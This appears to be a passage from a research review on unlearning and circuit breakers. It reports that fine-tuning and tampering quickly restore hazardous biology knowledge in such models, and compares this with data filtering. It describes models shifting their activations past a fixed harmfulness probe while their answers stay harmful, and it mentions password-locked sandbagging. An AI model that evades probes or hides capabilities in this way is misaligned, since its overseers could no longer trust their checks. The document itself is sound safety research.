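*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trains models that initially have no working refusal mechanism against a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts harmfulness from activations. When the probe stayed fixed during training, the models learned to shift their activations across its decision boundary, but their answers remained largely harmful and harmfulness was still linearly encoded in the activations.

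The loss in representation rerouting always compares new activations with those of the original model, so the training target is fixed even though no probe is involved. Anyone using a probe to check whether harmful information is gone should therefore train a new one on the finished model. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there, though the model may be unable to use it. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

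The password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* give direct evidence that RR can gate a capability without erasing it.

### How quickly fine-tuning restores knowledge

Fine-tuning is a more general test because it doesn't need a password. Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology. They then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering with the embeddings, activations or weights. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%, and on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. RMU is RR's forerunner, and TAR is a method designed to resist tampering.

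| Training | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before any tampering, a model trained with RR scores close to guessing on biology, prompts barely raise that score, and the model still converses well. Che and colleagues gave RR the highest unlearning score of the eight methods, 0.96 out of 1, based on how much hazardous knowledge was removed and how much usefulness remained. Yet the best tampering attack recovered 40 of the 44 points that RR had taken off the biology score.

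Adding LAT to RMU did not help in this comparison. The model forgot less and recovered to a higher score than with RMU alone, whereas in the earlier unlearning experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT made knowledge harder to bring back. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model had difficulty producing fluent text, so the result is little evidence about how to protect a useful model.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points. A model is unlikely to learn the answers to a broad biology exam from so little training, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

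A model can do well on this exam without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Fine-tuning might therefore raise a score partly by teaching a model to exploit such patterns. Choosing the longest answer could account for some of RR's recovery to 66%, but not all of it.

Fine-tuning is a conservative test for a hosted model, because users can't change the weights. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the biology score at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also did at least as well as the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack on 60 models. A model that withstands fine-tuning is therefore likely to withstand prompts. The converse doesn't hold, since RR resisted every prompt attack in the comparison but failed under tampering.

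### A model that never learned the material

These results would be easier to interpret next to a model that really lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built such models by filtering documents about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They also applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to the model trained on unfiltered data.

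To reduce shortcuts, they dropped exam questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology papers more than ten times as long as the models with other defences did. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. So restoring knowledge that a model truly lacks takes a great deal of new material. RR models, by contrast, recovered their knowledge quickly, which supports the view that it had been suppressed.

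Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text provides stronger evidence, because the text contains little of the material that the exam covers. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT. Learning new biology is unlikely to explain this failure. The result also means that a company could undo the protection by accident while adapting an open model for a harmless purpose.

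O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models a passage that contained the answer to each question. The filtered models could use the passage and did well, but the models with circuit breaking still did badly. A lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, so circuit breaking must interfere with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from, as a gate would. This is also useful, because a filtered model connected to a search engine could look up what it never learned.

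The two defences complement each other. Models with both resisted attacks on their activations better than models with either alone, and they also resisted prompts filled with example questions and answers. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a passage containing the answer, probably because the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaker and the passage then supplied the missing knowledge.

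These models had no chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not willingness to help with a harmful request. Filtering the training data is also less suited to preventing harms that need no specialist knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive letter can probably write a fraudulent one, and no developer could remove every persuasive letter from the data.
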